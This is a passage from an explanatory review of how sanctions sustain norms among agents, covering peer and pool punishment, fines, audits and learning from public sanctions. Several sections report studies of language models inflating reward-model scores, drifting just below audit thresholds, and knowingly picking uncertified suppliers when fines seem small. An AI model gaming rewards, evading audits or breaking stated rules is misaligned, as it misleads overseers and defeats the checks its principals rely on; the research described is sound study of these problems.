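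On the content platform, an agent that doesn't report a defamatory comment may not have read it, and only another agent that has read the comment could object to the failure to report it. Records of who has read what would help, but someone would have to keep and share them.

To solve this, Mahmoud and colleagues had agents learn from their own experience instead of copying. Each agent separately tracks the points it has gained and lost by violating the norm, lost by punishing others, and lost by failing to punish. After each round, agents with a below-average total adjust their traits by one seventh. For example, such an agent lowers its boldness if it gained 6 points from two violations but lost 27 from being punished. If it also lost 4 points by punishing others and 18 by failing to punish, it raises its vengefulness. One time in a hundred, an agent due to adjust picks random traits instead.

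With this rule, the norm survived in all runs, including million-step runs in which agents could punish a failure to punish only if they had seen the original violation. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the small adjustments, because one agent that stops punishing can shift others only slightly in its direction, and they then correct it.

This result needs to be treated with caution. The agents no longer see each other's traits, but each still has to know the average score, which somebody must compute from everyone's private totals. The rule also raises an agent's vengefulness by default when that agent has neither spent anything on punishing nor lost anything by failing to punish, which may account for some of the stability. All 20 agents use the same rule, so the simulations don't show whether a selfish owner could do better by giving their agent a rule that punishes less.

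### Paying for punishment in advance

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that agents reluctant to punish could pay a levy to a central authority to do it for them. They didn't model this kind of pool punishment, but earlier work had.

A pool costs money even if nobody violates the norm. Suppose the four agents in the public goods game each pay 1 token per round into a pool, which comes to 40 tokens over ten rounds. If peers punish violations themselves, they spend 8 tokens in total on each one. The pool is therefore cheaper only if peers would otherwise have to punish more than five violations in those ten rounds.

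Because of the fee, agents that pay into a pool also always earn less than contributors that don't. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) contrasts this with peer punishment. When there are no violators, peer punishers earn exactly as much as contributors that never punish, so lower earnings don't drive them out.

A fee that funds a punishment pool makes second-order free riders visible. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) points out that if everyone contributes to the public good, nobody can tell an agent that would punish from one that wouldn't. But an agent that hasn't paid the fee is easy to identify, and the pool can fine it.

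*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared peer and pool punishment in a population whose members imitate those who earn more. The result depended on whether second-order free riders could be fined. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) summarises the result for populations in which anyone may meet anyone else. If second-order free riders go unpunished, pool punishers always lose and peer punishers prevail. Pool punishment can prevail only if it also covers agents that contribute but don't pay the fee that funds punishment.

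*Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) builds on this model. Groups of five form at random. A contribution costs 1, and the game triples it and divides it among the other four members. The fee for the pool is 0.7. If at least one member pays it, the pool fines every member that doesn't contribute. An agent can also stay out of the game and receive a safe payoff of 1.

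The next table shows what an agent earns if its four partners all contribute and pay the fee. The fine is 2 instead of the 1.5 that Schoenmakers and colleagues used in their simulations, because at 1.5 an agent would earn more by paying the fine than by contributing and paying into the pool.

| Strategy | Payoff if the pool fines only non-contributors | Payoff if it also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
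| Contributes and pays the fee | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but doesn't pay (second-order free rider) | 2 | 0 |
| Does neither (free rider) | 1 | −1 |
| Stays out (loner) | 1 | 1 |

If the pool fines only non-contributors, second-order free riders earn the most and replace those who pay into it. The pool then disappears, so free riders replace the second-order free riders. Free riders alone earn nothing, so loners, who stay out, replace them. Once everyone stays out, contributors can start again as soon as two of them meet.

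The population keeps repeating this cycle. If new strategies are rare and agents reliably imitate higher earners, the population spends twice as long in each of the other three states as in the one where everybody pays. The contributors that replace a population of loners are as likely to be second-order free riders as payers, so payers take over in only about half the cycles. On average, agents earn barely more than if they had all stayed out.

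If the pool also fines non-payers any amount above the fee, paying becomes the best choice and the cycle stops. Everyone then earns 1.3, instead of the 2 they would earn if they all contributed without needing a pool.

### Getting a pool started

In this model, a pool can't get started unless agents have the option to stay out. In a population of free riders, a lone payer spends 1.7 on its contribution and the fee and gets nothing back. A payer among loners, the agents who stay out, loses nothing, so a pool can start there. If participation is compulsory and the pool fines only non-contributors, every agent ends up free riding.

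*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) suggests that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations, even when agents have the option to stay out. Its model adds a matching fund that rewards contributors. The fund starts cooperation, a punishment pool then forms alongside it, and the rewards eventually disappear. The pool then survives by punishing those that don't contribute to it. A platform's operator could similarly subsidise good behaviour early on and ask for enforcement fees later.

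A pool also seems to solve the problem of who punishes agents that don't punish non-punishers. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that with peer punishment, the same difficulty recurs at each level. Once nobody breaks the norm, agents that would punish violators can't be told apart from those that wouldn't, and the same is true of punishing non-punishers. With a pool, a single fee pays for all the punishment, so an agent has no further task to skip. This works because the models assume an authority that always spends the fees as intended. If the authority might pocket them, someone has to supervise it, and the problem returns in another form.

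Where agents interact only with neighbours, the findings are less clear. *Phase diagrams* reports that pool punishment can survive on a grid even if nobody punishes second-order free riders, because the strategies form moving patterns that protect the agents who contribute to the pool. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment* finds instead that a pool lasts only if it penalises second-order free riders heavily enough to stop them from prevailing. In that model the pool can run empty when too few agents contribute to it, which may explain the difference.

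Second-order free riding can even help a norm. Some free riders punish agents that contribute, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Like punishing free riders, this lowers the punisher's own payoff. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), free riders that avoid this loss by not punishing form a layer around groups of contributors that punish free riding. The layer shields these groups from the antisocial punishers. This happens only if the benefits of contributing are high enough for cooperation to survive through the network structure alone, so it doesn't help a society that needs punishment to get cooperation started.

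### A pool that everyone can see

In the models so far, agents decide whether to contribute without knowing whether their group has a pool. Schoenmakers and colleagues let them find out first. This allows a new strategy, the opportunist, which pays no fee and contributes only if a pool exists. It behaves like a free rider when there is no pool and like a second-order free rider when there is one.

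Opportunists make enforcement possible here. In a population of free riders without a pool, an opportunist does just as well as anyone else, so opportunists can become common by chance. A payer grouped with opportunists then gets them all to contribute. It earns 1.3, while agents in groups without a payer earn nothing, so others start to imitate it. The pool can therefore become established even if nobody can stay out and nobody fines non-payers.

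It doesn't end with everyone paying, however. A payer always earns 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of its four partners pays and nothing if none does. If x is the share of opportunists, the chance that none of the partners pays is x⁴, and the two strategies do equally well when

2 × (1 − x⁴) = 1.3.

This gives x ≈ 0.77, so fewer than a quarter of the agents pay. About 73% of groups have at least one payer and cooperate fully. In the other 27%, everyone waits for somebody else to pay and nobody contributes.

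The average payoff is therefore still 1.3, the same as if everybody paid. The agents save most of the fees but lose the same amount in the groups that end up without a pool. Visibility helps enforcement start and last, but doesn't by itself make it cheaper.

If payers split a pool's total cost of 0.7, the share of opportunists falls to about 65% and the average payoff rises to 1.65. If the pool also fines non-payers, everyone pays 0.14 and earns 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. This is probably the paper's best design for a platform, since the cost of running a monitoring system need not rise with each extra member who helps fund it.

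This only works if agents know about the pool that funds enforcement. In a version of the model where only some agents find out and staying out has a lower payoff, about three quarters had to be informed before opportunists and payers could coexist stably. Opportunists that don't know about the pool free ride and get fined, so they benefit from publicity as much as the payers do. An agent platform could attach a notice to each task saying that enforcement is funded, though agents might ignore it unless they could check it.

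The result is also less certain if one payer can't fund an effective pool. Schoenmakers and colleagues tested groups of ten in which every payer added 0.6 to the fine. Since contributing costs 1, deterring an opportunist takes two payers, and a lone payer wastes its fee. Payers and opportunists could still coexist, but when agents had to play, some starting populations ended up with no pool. Pools did best when a small fee bought a large fine.

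### Compliance can outlast the willingness to enforce

Whether agents go on obeying a norm and whether they go on defending it are separate questions, and the conditions differ.

| Arrangement | Agents keep complying if | Agents keep enforcing if |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Enough peers punish to make violations unprofitable | Agents don't switch to the cheaper strategy of leaving it to others |
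| Peer punishment with a metanorm | Enough peers punish to make violations unprofitable | Ignoring a violation is likely to be noticed and costs more than punishing it |
| Pool that fines only violators | The fine exceeds the cost of complying and the pool has money | No lasting solution without visibility or a favourable network |
| Pool that also fines non-payers | The fine exceeds the cost of complying | The fine for not paying exceeds the fee |
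| Visible pool | Most agents know whether the pool exists | A few payers are enough to change how a group behaves |

Under peer punishment, compliance can hide a loss of willingness to enforce. If twenty agents never break a norm, their behaviour doesn't show whether all of them would punish a violation or none would. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore class a population with low boldness and low vengefulness as heading for collapse, even though it complies fully. When boldness and vengefulness are both high, violations are common, but they class the population as heading for an established norm because punishment will probably reduce the boldness. An operator that counted only violations would misjudge where both populations are heading.

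With a pool, the operator can track how many agents pay the fees. A drop means support for enforcement is falling, and it may appear well before anyone breaks the norm. But the fees measure only whether members will fund the enforcer, and a well-funded enforcer can still neglect its work.

Peers need a different test, and planted violations could provide one, as they can for paid monitors. Planted violations might also strengthen the norm. In Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, the metanorm failed when the remaining violations were too rare and too well hidden for anyone to be caught ignoring them. An occasional violation in plain sight would give agents a reason to keep punishing, though it would do some harm and whoever punished it would lose some points.

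## How sanctions move agents toward compliance

An enforcer with enough money to punish every violation can still achieve little if agents don't respond to sanctions. A sanction can affect an agent that already knows the rule in three ways: by making violations less profitable, by signalling that others disapprove, and by showing that the enforcer is active or has a legitimate claim to obedience. An agent that doesn't know the rule may infer it from sanctions, but that is a separate problem.

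Sanctions only need to change the behaviour of agents that wouldn't comply without them. In an experiment in *Why people follow rules*, about 55% of participants obeyed a traffic-light rule even though breaking it harmed nobody and carried no penalty. The share rose to 77.8% when violations affected others and participants also had strong incentives to comply.

### Raising the probability or the size of a penalty

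Deterrence in the public goods game depends only on whether the fine times its probability exceeds the 12 tokens gained, so a self-interested agent doesn't care whether the designer raises the fine or its probability. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model of applicants who can fake a qualification and may face an audit.

The choice between raising the probability of a fine and raising its size matters more to the enforcer. An authority has to check about twice as much behaviour to double the probability, but it can double the fine by changing one number in the rules, provided that violators can pay. Accordingly, the best audit probabilities in the model in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) fall as penalties grow.

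More checking also means more false accusations. Suppose a monitor accuses compliant agents a tenth as often as it catches violators. Because compliant agents then also risk a fine, a violator's expected fine has to exceed 12/0.9, or about 13.3 tokens. A 70% chance of losing 20 tokens is enough, and so is a 35% chance of losing 40. Compliant agents lose 1.4 tokens on average either way, but 7% of them are fined under the frequent checks and only 3.5% under the rarer ones. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that audits beyond the level needed for deterrence only lead to more false accusations against honest applicants, who eventually stop applying.

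Peers can raise the probability of detection by having more agents watch. If three agents each have an independent 20% chance of seeing a violation, at least one of them sees it 49% of the time. Larger fines are harder for peers to impose. If the punisher pays one token for every three it removes, a fine of 20 costs it 6.7 tokens and a fine of 40 costs it 13.3. The average cost per violation is 4.7 tokens in both examples above, but with the larger fine a single agent pays twice as much at once, so it has more reason to leave punishment to others.

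A fixed fine is also difficult to set. In *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) point out that such a fine can be too weak to deter violations or strong enough to harm the whole system, and that it ignores how serious and frequent the violations are. An authority with a complete record of violations could adjust its fines for both, but peers would have to share their records to do so.

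### Frequent mild audits in training

Agents that learn by trial and error may not treat a sanction's probability and size as interchangeable. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* while training language models to score highly on a reward model, a second program that estimates how good an answer is. A language model can learn to raise its score without improving its answers, for example by inventing confident details.

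Wang and colleagues audited some of the answers. Two stronger reward models rescored each audited answer, and a fine was subtracted if the original score had been much too high. They held the product of the audit probability and the fine rate constant, so more frequent audits had lower fine rates. Rare audits with high fine rates were barely better than no audits, while raising the probability from 2% to 20% increased the share of comparisons that the trained model won, according to independent judges, by about 4 percentage points.

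One possible reason is that rare audits give a learner little to learn from. A 2% audit rate covers about ten of the 512 answers per training step in the main experiments, and a 20% rate covers about a hundred. However, an audit in this design also replaces the inflated score, so more frequent audits remove more of the gain from violations even if the expected fine stays the same. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of audit probability from that of fine size.

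Random audits worked as well, per audit, as audits targeted at suspicious answers. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an early sign that models learn to evade a predictable rule.

People don't always respond to the size of a fine. In *Does the Sole Description of a Tax Authority Affect Tax Evasion?*, participants paid taxes for 20 periods and faced random audits. Fines of half, one or two times the evaded amount made no significant difference to evasion. But evasion was low at all three levels, which left little room for larger fines to reduce it.

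### Punishment with and without a message

An agent that fines a violator can also tell it that it has broken a norm. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, distinguish this from punishment that only makes the violator worse off.

In one simulation, agents meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0. A cooperator can then punish a defector. Each agent's behaviour depends on its past payoffs and on the norm's salience, meaning how much the norm seems to matter in its group. Punishment with a message raises salience three times as much as punishment alone, and seeing a defector go unpunished lowers it.

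A penalty of 3 points reduces the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 2, below the 3 points from cooperating. At this penalty, punishment with a message produced widespread cooperation, but punishment without one needed a larger penalty. With a penalty of 5, the total damage per time step was 24.4 points without messages and 7.9 with them. Villatoro and colleagues describe this as a 32% reduction, but by their figures the damage was 67% lower with messages, or about 33% of the level without them.

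Agents could also adjust the penalty, lowering it when defections fell and raising it when too many persisted. This reduced the damage to 10.9 points with bare punishment and 4.3 with messages. Under bare punishment, however, the penalty cycled. Agents lowered it in response to cooperation until defecting was advantageous again, then raised it in response to the resulting defections.

Punishment with a message also made cooperation more robust. When the researchers added defectors to an established population, cooperation collapsed after 100 newcomers under punishment alone but remained high after 200 when punishment came with messages. These results depend heavily on the assumption that agents care about norms and that messages make norms more salient. The researchers based the weights on experiments with people, so the model is not arbitrary, but a purely self-interested program would ignore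 the message. The agents also ignore what they lose by punishing when they decide whether to punish again, so the model avoids the second-order free-rider problem.

### What happened when people lost the power to punish

In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) tested the same distinction with 144 students in Valencia. Groups of four played a public goods game for 30 rounds, with 20 tokens per person in each round. The first and last ten rounds were the same for everyone. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could pay one token to remove three from another member. Others could send a free message stating how much one should contribute and choose one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. The remaining groups could do both.

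| Average per person | Message only | Punishment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–10 | 8.33 | 6.25 | 8.23 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–20 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 14.46 |
| Contribution, rounds 21–30 | 5.05 | 3.75 | 9.08 |
| Punishment points sent | None possible | 1.24 | 0.16 |

Groups with both options contributed the most and punished far less often. Their earnings in rounds 11 to 20 were 31% higher than those of groups that could only punish. They also earned more than they had in the first ten rounds, which groups in the other two treatments did not.

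After round 20, contributions fell in all three treatments. They averaged 3.3 tokens below their starting level in the message groups and 2.5 below in the punishment groups, but stayed 0.9 above it in groups that had used both. Using both therefore had some lasting effect, though ten rounds are too few to show how long it would persist.

Some of the gap in rounds 16 to 20 already existed at the start. Groups with both options raised their contributions by 6.2 tokens compared with their first ten rounds, and groups with punishment alone by 4.4, a smaller difference than in the raw averages. Each treatment had only 12 groups, and the overall difference in rounds 16 to 20 was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

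Besides expressing disapproval, the messages named an amount, which helped members agree on what to contribute, and one of the reasons was a threat. If agents already know exactly what the norm requires, they may gain less from hearing it again.

### When a fine becomes a price

A fine without a message can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks of observation, six centres began to charge 10 shekels per child when a parent was more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose significantly over the next twelve weeks and didn't fall after the centres removed the fine.

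Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what parents learned from the fine. The original arrangement didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so they could imagine anything from an annoyed teacher to losing their place. Parents could infer from the fine that the consequence was just 10 shekels. They kept that information after the fine ended, which may be why lateness stayed high. The fine may also have led parents to see lateness as a service they could buy without feeling guilty.

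The two explanations suggest that agents are likely to treat a fine as a price when the amount is known and smaller than the gain, paying it settles the matter, and nobody objects to the behaviour itself. When a French city fined parents for lateness, delays did not increase as they had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine increased with the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the scheme combined all these features, the case doesn't show which of them mattered.

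This is a reason for the content platform not to charge a flat fine of 5 tokens for every forbidden post. An advertiser that earned 8 tokens from each one could pay the fine and still profit. Raising the fine for repeated violations and eventually removing the advertiser would make that harder.

### Fines and AI purchasing agents

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner cartridge supplier. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost at least $2,400 extra. The uncertified suppliers also delivered faster.

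The researchers varied how firmly the prompt stated the rule and what it told the agent about enforcement. They ran each combination 25 times per model. The prompts described likelihood in words without giving numerical probabilities, so the expected fines below rest on probabilities the researchers assumed.

| Fine level | Chance of an audit, as described to the agent | Fine | Assumed expected fine |
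|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not mentioned | None | None |
| Small | Unlikely but possible | $2,400 | $480 |
| Medium | Possible | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| Large | Likely | $7,200 | $5,760 |

When the prompt included the regulation's requirement to use certified suppliers but no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine lowered compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini returned to 100% with the large fine. Five models stayed at 100% with the small fine, and some of the other declines were too small to be good evidence of an effect with 25 trials.

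The effect was broader when the prompt described the regulation neutrally instead of as a command. The small fine then reduced compliance from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5, from 71% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Overall compliance across all phrasings and fine levels ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model.

Okamoto and colleagues interpret the declines as agents treating the fine as a price. That fits the results, but agents given the small-fine prompt also read that an audit was unlikely, so they may have responded to the weak enforcement rather than to a price. Testing a prompt that mentions unlikely audits without naming an amount would help separate these explanations. Audit probability and fine size also rise together across the levels, so the study can't show which restores compliance.

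In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation but still recommended an uncertified supplier, so the violations were rarely due to agents overlooking the rule.

### Competing authorities and news about peers

An agent may also comply because it accepts the authority behind a rule. Okamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a note in which a manager gave employees blanket permission to choose any supplier. With the neutral wording, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. Large fines limited the drop somewhat, but mostly in models that already followed the rule reliably.

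A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance even more, to between 0% and 4% in five models, whatever the fine. The regulation came from the state, so these agents gave more weight to their own company than to a higher legal authority. A platform's sanctions may similarly have to compete with instructions from an agent's owner.

A prompt that told agents to obey the law regardless of what users asked helped some models much more than others. Across nine kinds of pressure from employees, it raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. With this prompt, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

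News about enforcement could change compliance substantially even when the stated fine stayed the same. When agents facing the small fine learned that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. GLM barely responded. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant only for Nemotron 3 Super (41 points) and Grok (28 points).

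The stated fine alone can't explain the improvement. Even if an audit were certain, a $2,400 fine would only equal the extra cost of the cheapest certified supplier. Agents may have expected other negative consequences, taken the news as evidence that the authority was serious, or been reminded of the norm. Okamoto and colleagues recognise all these possibilities, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

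*Contagion and escalation of rule violations* found that people broke a rule much more often after seeing others break it, while seeing others follow it had little effect. However, the participants observed the behaviour itself, whereas the purchasing agents heard how the enforcer had responded to it.

### Why a rule may work in one setting and fail in another

*Learning to Behave* (Bojja and E, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for norm statements. The study tested five sets of rules on two Gemini-2.5 agents that competed repeatedly in a market where one firm moves first and the other responds. The unwanted behaviour was predation, or trying to drive out the competitor. Norm statements alone, which Bojja and E call "cheap talk", had little effect. Combining them with clear enforcement that occurred with some probability moved behaviour away from predation.

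This seems to conflict with the purchasing study, where a firmly worded rule was often enough. But predation occurred only about 13% of the time even without governance, so there was limited room to reduce it. The purchasing rule was also easy to check, since a supplier either had a certificate or didn't, while predatory behaviour can be hard to distinguish from merely competitive behaviour. The studies also used different models, so they don't show whether norm statements generally work.

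Bojja and E also found that behaviour settled early and then persisted. If this holds elsewhere, a sanction in the first few rounds could be more useful than a larger one later, and an enforcer that starts slowly would have trouble changing behaviour afterwards.

### Keeping enforcement visible

Long periods without enforcement can make agents doubt that anyone is watching. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models firms that don't know how much capacity an inspector has. Each period without an audit makes low capacity seem more likely, even though the inspector hasn't changed.

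Suppose an inspector audits either half of all periods or one in ten, and firms initially consider both rates equally likely. They put the chance of an audit in any period at 30%. After five periods without one, they should be 95% sure that the inspector audits at the lower rate, and their estimate falls to 12%. A fine that was just large enough to deter violations at the start would now have to be two and a half times as large.

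An authority can prevent this by publishing the number of checks it makes, including those that find nothing. All agents face the same enforcer, so one report informs them all. Peers can't do this as easily, because an agent that sees one peer punish a violation learns less about whether the others would. Peers could announce their checks too, but someone would have to verify the announcements.

### Whether it matters who punishes

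For an agent that cares only about its payoff, losing 24 tokens to a platform is the same as losing them to a neighbour, unless it can retaliate. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) reviewed experiments with people and found that peer punishment often provokes retaliation instead of cooperation. It can also look like an attempt to get ahead, because a peer that spends one token to remove three gains two relative to its target. An institution that doesn't compete with its members could avoid this impression.

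The number of punishers can matter even if the penalty stays the same. In *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2012) grouped each participant with three programmed players, without revealing that they were programs. One, two or three of these players punished the participant, always reducing the payoff to zero. Participants cooperated most when all three punished them. The researchers suggest that joint punishment looks less like a personal attack and more like the defence of a norm. This supports giving several peers a role in punishment, but the short paper reports no sample size or significance test, and the experiment included no central authority for comparison.

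The rest of this evidence has the same gap. Only peers could punish the students in Valencia, and only a state regulator could fine the purchasing agents. None of these studies changes only whether an authority or a peer imposes the sanction while holding its probability, size and message constant. Experiments with elected enforcers come closer to testing legitimacy.

There is better evidence that an enforcer's motive matters, at least to people. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, gave participants $20 to keep or split equally with someone else. A third person could then deduct $5 or $10 from them. About 58% of participants shared when there was no punisher and 59% when the punisher was unpaid, but only 49% when the punisher earned a bonus for punishing.

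In a repeated version, paid punishers penalised 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair ones, compared with 51% and 8% for unpaid punishers. At these rates, with a $10 penalty, keeping the money was $5.10 more profitable than sharing under paid punishers and $5.70 more profitable under unpaid ones. Sharing fell with paid punishers, even though payoffs alone would have favoured slightly more of it. The drop began before participants had experienced any punishment.

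Paying punishers no longer did harm when the rules let them penalise only selfish choices. This matters for systems that pay agents to find violations. The token mechanism of Alechina and colleagues requires a volunteer to show evidence before it collects a reward, so honest agents have less reason to fear being accused for the sake of the reward. A platform that paid for unverified accusations would lack this protection, although it is unclear whether software agents would care about an accuser's motive as people do.

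## Learning from others' sanctions what is forbidden

An agent that joins a society without knowing its norms can infer some of them from what other agents punish, but only if the punishers mostly agree. Peers may disagree because each may apply its own standard, whereas a single authority applies one standard, even if it is a bad one.

Disagreement also weakens deterrence. Suppose ten agents each take 3 tokens from anyone they think has broken a norm, and an advertiser earns 12 tokens more from an unlabelled post than from a labelled one. If all ten object to unlabelled posts, the advertiser loses 30 tokens by leaving out the label. If six object to unlabelled posts and four object to labelled ones, the advertiser loses 18 tokens by leaving out the label and 12 by including it. Leaving it out then adds only 6 tokens in penalties, which is less than the 12 tokens gained, so the advertiser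 leaves out the label even though all ten agents are willing to punish.

### One classification, many punishers

Agents can avoid this problem if one institution decides what counts as a violation and ordinary members do all the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, modelled this arrangement, which they see in medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and merchant guilds. The model has six premises:

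1. Two buyers, A and B, deal with the same seller in every period and pay in advance. Neither cares what happens to the other.
2. From time to time, the seller has a chance to save money by delivering something that the buyer considers wrongful and worthless.
3. Each buyer judges deliveries by a private standard that nobody else can predict. The same late delivery might ruin A's plans and make no difference to B.
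4. No authority can penalise the seller. A buyer can only refuse to trade for a period, and then it loses its own profit from the trade.
5. A boycott by one buyer doesn't deter the seller, but a boycott by both does.
6. An institution with no power to punish classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. Everyone can find out how it would classify any delivery, and expects its classifications to stay the same.

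Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and everyone values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's. The seller saves 6 by cheating one buyer. Losing one sale in the next period costs it 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and losing two costs it 7.2, so only a joint boycott deters it. In general, for a price P, a delivery cost c and a discount factor δ, the seller gives in to two buyers but not to one if

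δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

With these numbers, c has to be between about 4.7 and 6.4.

### Why a buyer would boycott on another's behalf

Now suppose that a proper delivery is worth 15 to a buyer, and that an undeterred seller cheats each buyer in one period out of five. A buyer then earns an average of 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per period, so it keeps buying even from an undeterred seller. If A starts a boycott over a wrong it has suffered, B gives up this average gain of 2 per period by joining.

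If B joins the boycott, the seller will in future avoid everything the institution classifies as wrongful, including some of the deliveries B objects to. If the institution classifies a share r of those deliveries as wrongful, B gains 0.2 × 15 × r = 3r in each later period, which is worth 27r today. B should therefore join if r is above 2/27, or about 7%. A needs a higher r because it has to boycott for two periods without knowing whether B will follow. If A thinks B has an even chance of following, r has to be at least 31%. These thresholds are low because the benefits last indefinitely. If B valued next period's profit at only half of this period's, it would need an r of two thirds.

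It is less obvious why B would boycott again if the seller later cheated A a second time, since A's loss is already in the past and B hasn't lost anything. Hadfield and Weingast's answer is that B boycotts to show that the institution's classification still suits it. A buyer's private standard can change, so the others never know whether this is still true. If B goes on buying, A and the seller conclude that it isn't. They expect no more joint boycotts, A stops taking part, and the seller goes back to cheating. B would save 2 but lose the 27r.

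This removes the need for a metanorm. Hadfield and Weingast deliberately exclude strategies in which buyers punish each other for failing to punish. But this works only because neither buyer can deter the seller alone. In a market where any 60 of 100 buyers can deter a seller, a boycott usually succeeds or fails regardless of what one buyer does, so buyers are again tempted by second-order free riding.

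The classification also needs to protect only those whose help is necessary. In Hadfield and Weingast's example, buyers A and B belong to the elite and a third buyer is a peasant. If A and B can deter the seller alone, the rules can ignore every wrong done to the peasant. On the content platform, a few well-connected agents might similarly support rules that leave newcomers unprotected.

The model also leaves out false accusations. In the model, a buyer who is satisfied with a delivery says nothing, even if the institution would judge the delivery wrongful. A real buyer could threaten to start a boycott unless the seller gave a discount.

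### A learner trained on public sanctions

Agents may be able to learn a standard from a record of past punishments even if no institution publishes one. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that do this through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

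The agents move around a simulated world and can zap each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives these records, but none can see another's rewards or decision rules. This arrangement suits a society of agents with different owners, who may want to keep their agents' goals private.

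Vinitsky and colleagues added two things to an ordinary learner. The first is a classifier, a separate neural network that estimates the probability q that the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. Training minimises an error of −log q if the observer fired and −log(1 − q) if it didn't. An estimate of 90% gives an error of 0.11 if the observer fired and 2.30 if it didn't, so training moves the estimates towards what the group does.

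The second addition is a motive to punish in line with the group. An agent receives a bonus for zapping another if its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty if the probability is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither, so it isn't penalised for ignoring a violation.

The agents played two games in which they had to agree on one kind of work and stop others from benefiting without doing it. In the harvest game, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Agents can replant berries in another colour, but they prefer eating to replanting. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. The clean-up game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if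 agents clean one kind more than the other.

Agents take on the colour of the work they did last and tend to turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders easy to spot. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. If a second zap follows soon afterwards, the agent is removed for another 25 steps and loses 10 points.

The comparison agents had the same learning algorithm and the same beam, but no classifier and no motive to follow the group. Over 20 runs of the harvest game and 10 of the clean-up game, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from being punished. In the harvest game, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average.

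Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the harvest game and more often in the clean-up game, so they did not achieve this by punishing less. Ordinary learners used the beam partly to drive rivals away from food. With the classifier, an agent was more likely to be zapped for departing from the group's chosen work, which gave it a consistent signal to learn from.

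In further tests in the clean-up game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they had observed themselves earned less than they did with the full public record, but still more than the ordinary learners. The public record therefore helps but is not essential. On a real platform, someone would have to maintain the record and keep out false entries, so part of this distributed system would probably be centralised.

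The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps, because when it continued, total reward rose early and then fell sharply. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Once agents stop committing a violation, the classifier receives no new examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves. Or it may learn from stray zaps that hit cooperative agents early on, and then recommend punishing cooperation. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems but also stops it from learning that a norm has changed, which would be a serious drawback on a platform that revises its rules.

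### Agreement on a bad norm

The classifier predicts what the group punishes, whether or not the group is right. Early in training, agents plant and zap roughly at random. If they happen to plant slightly more of one colour and punish other behaviour slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern, the bonuses reinforce it, and the group settles on that colour.

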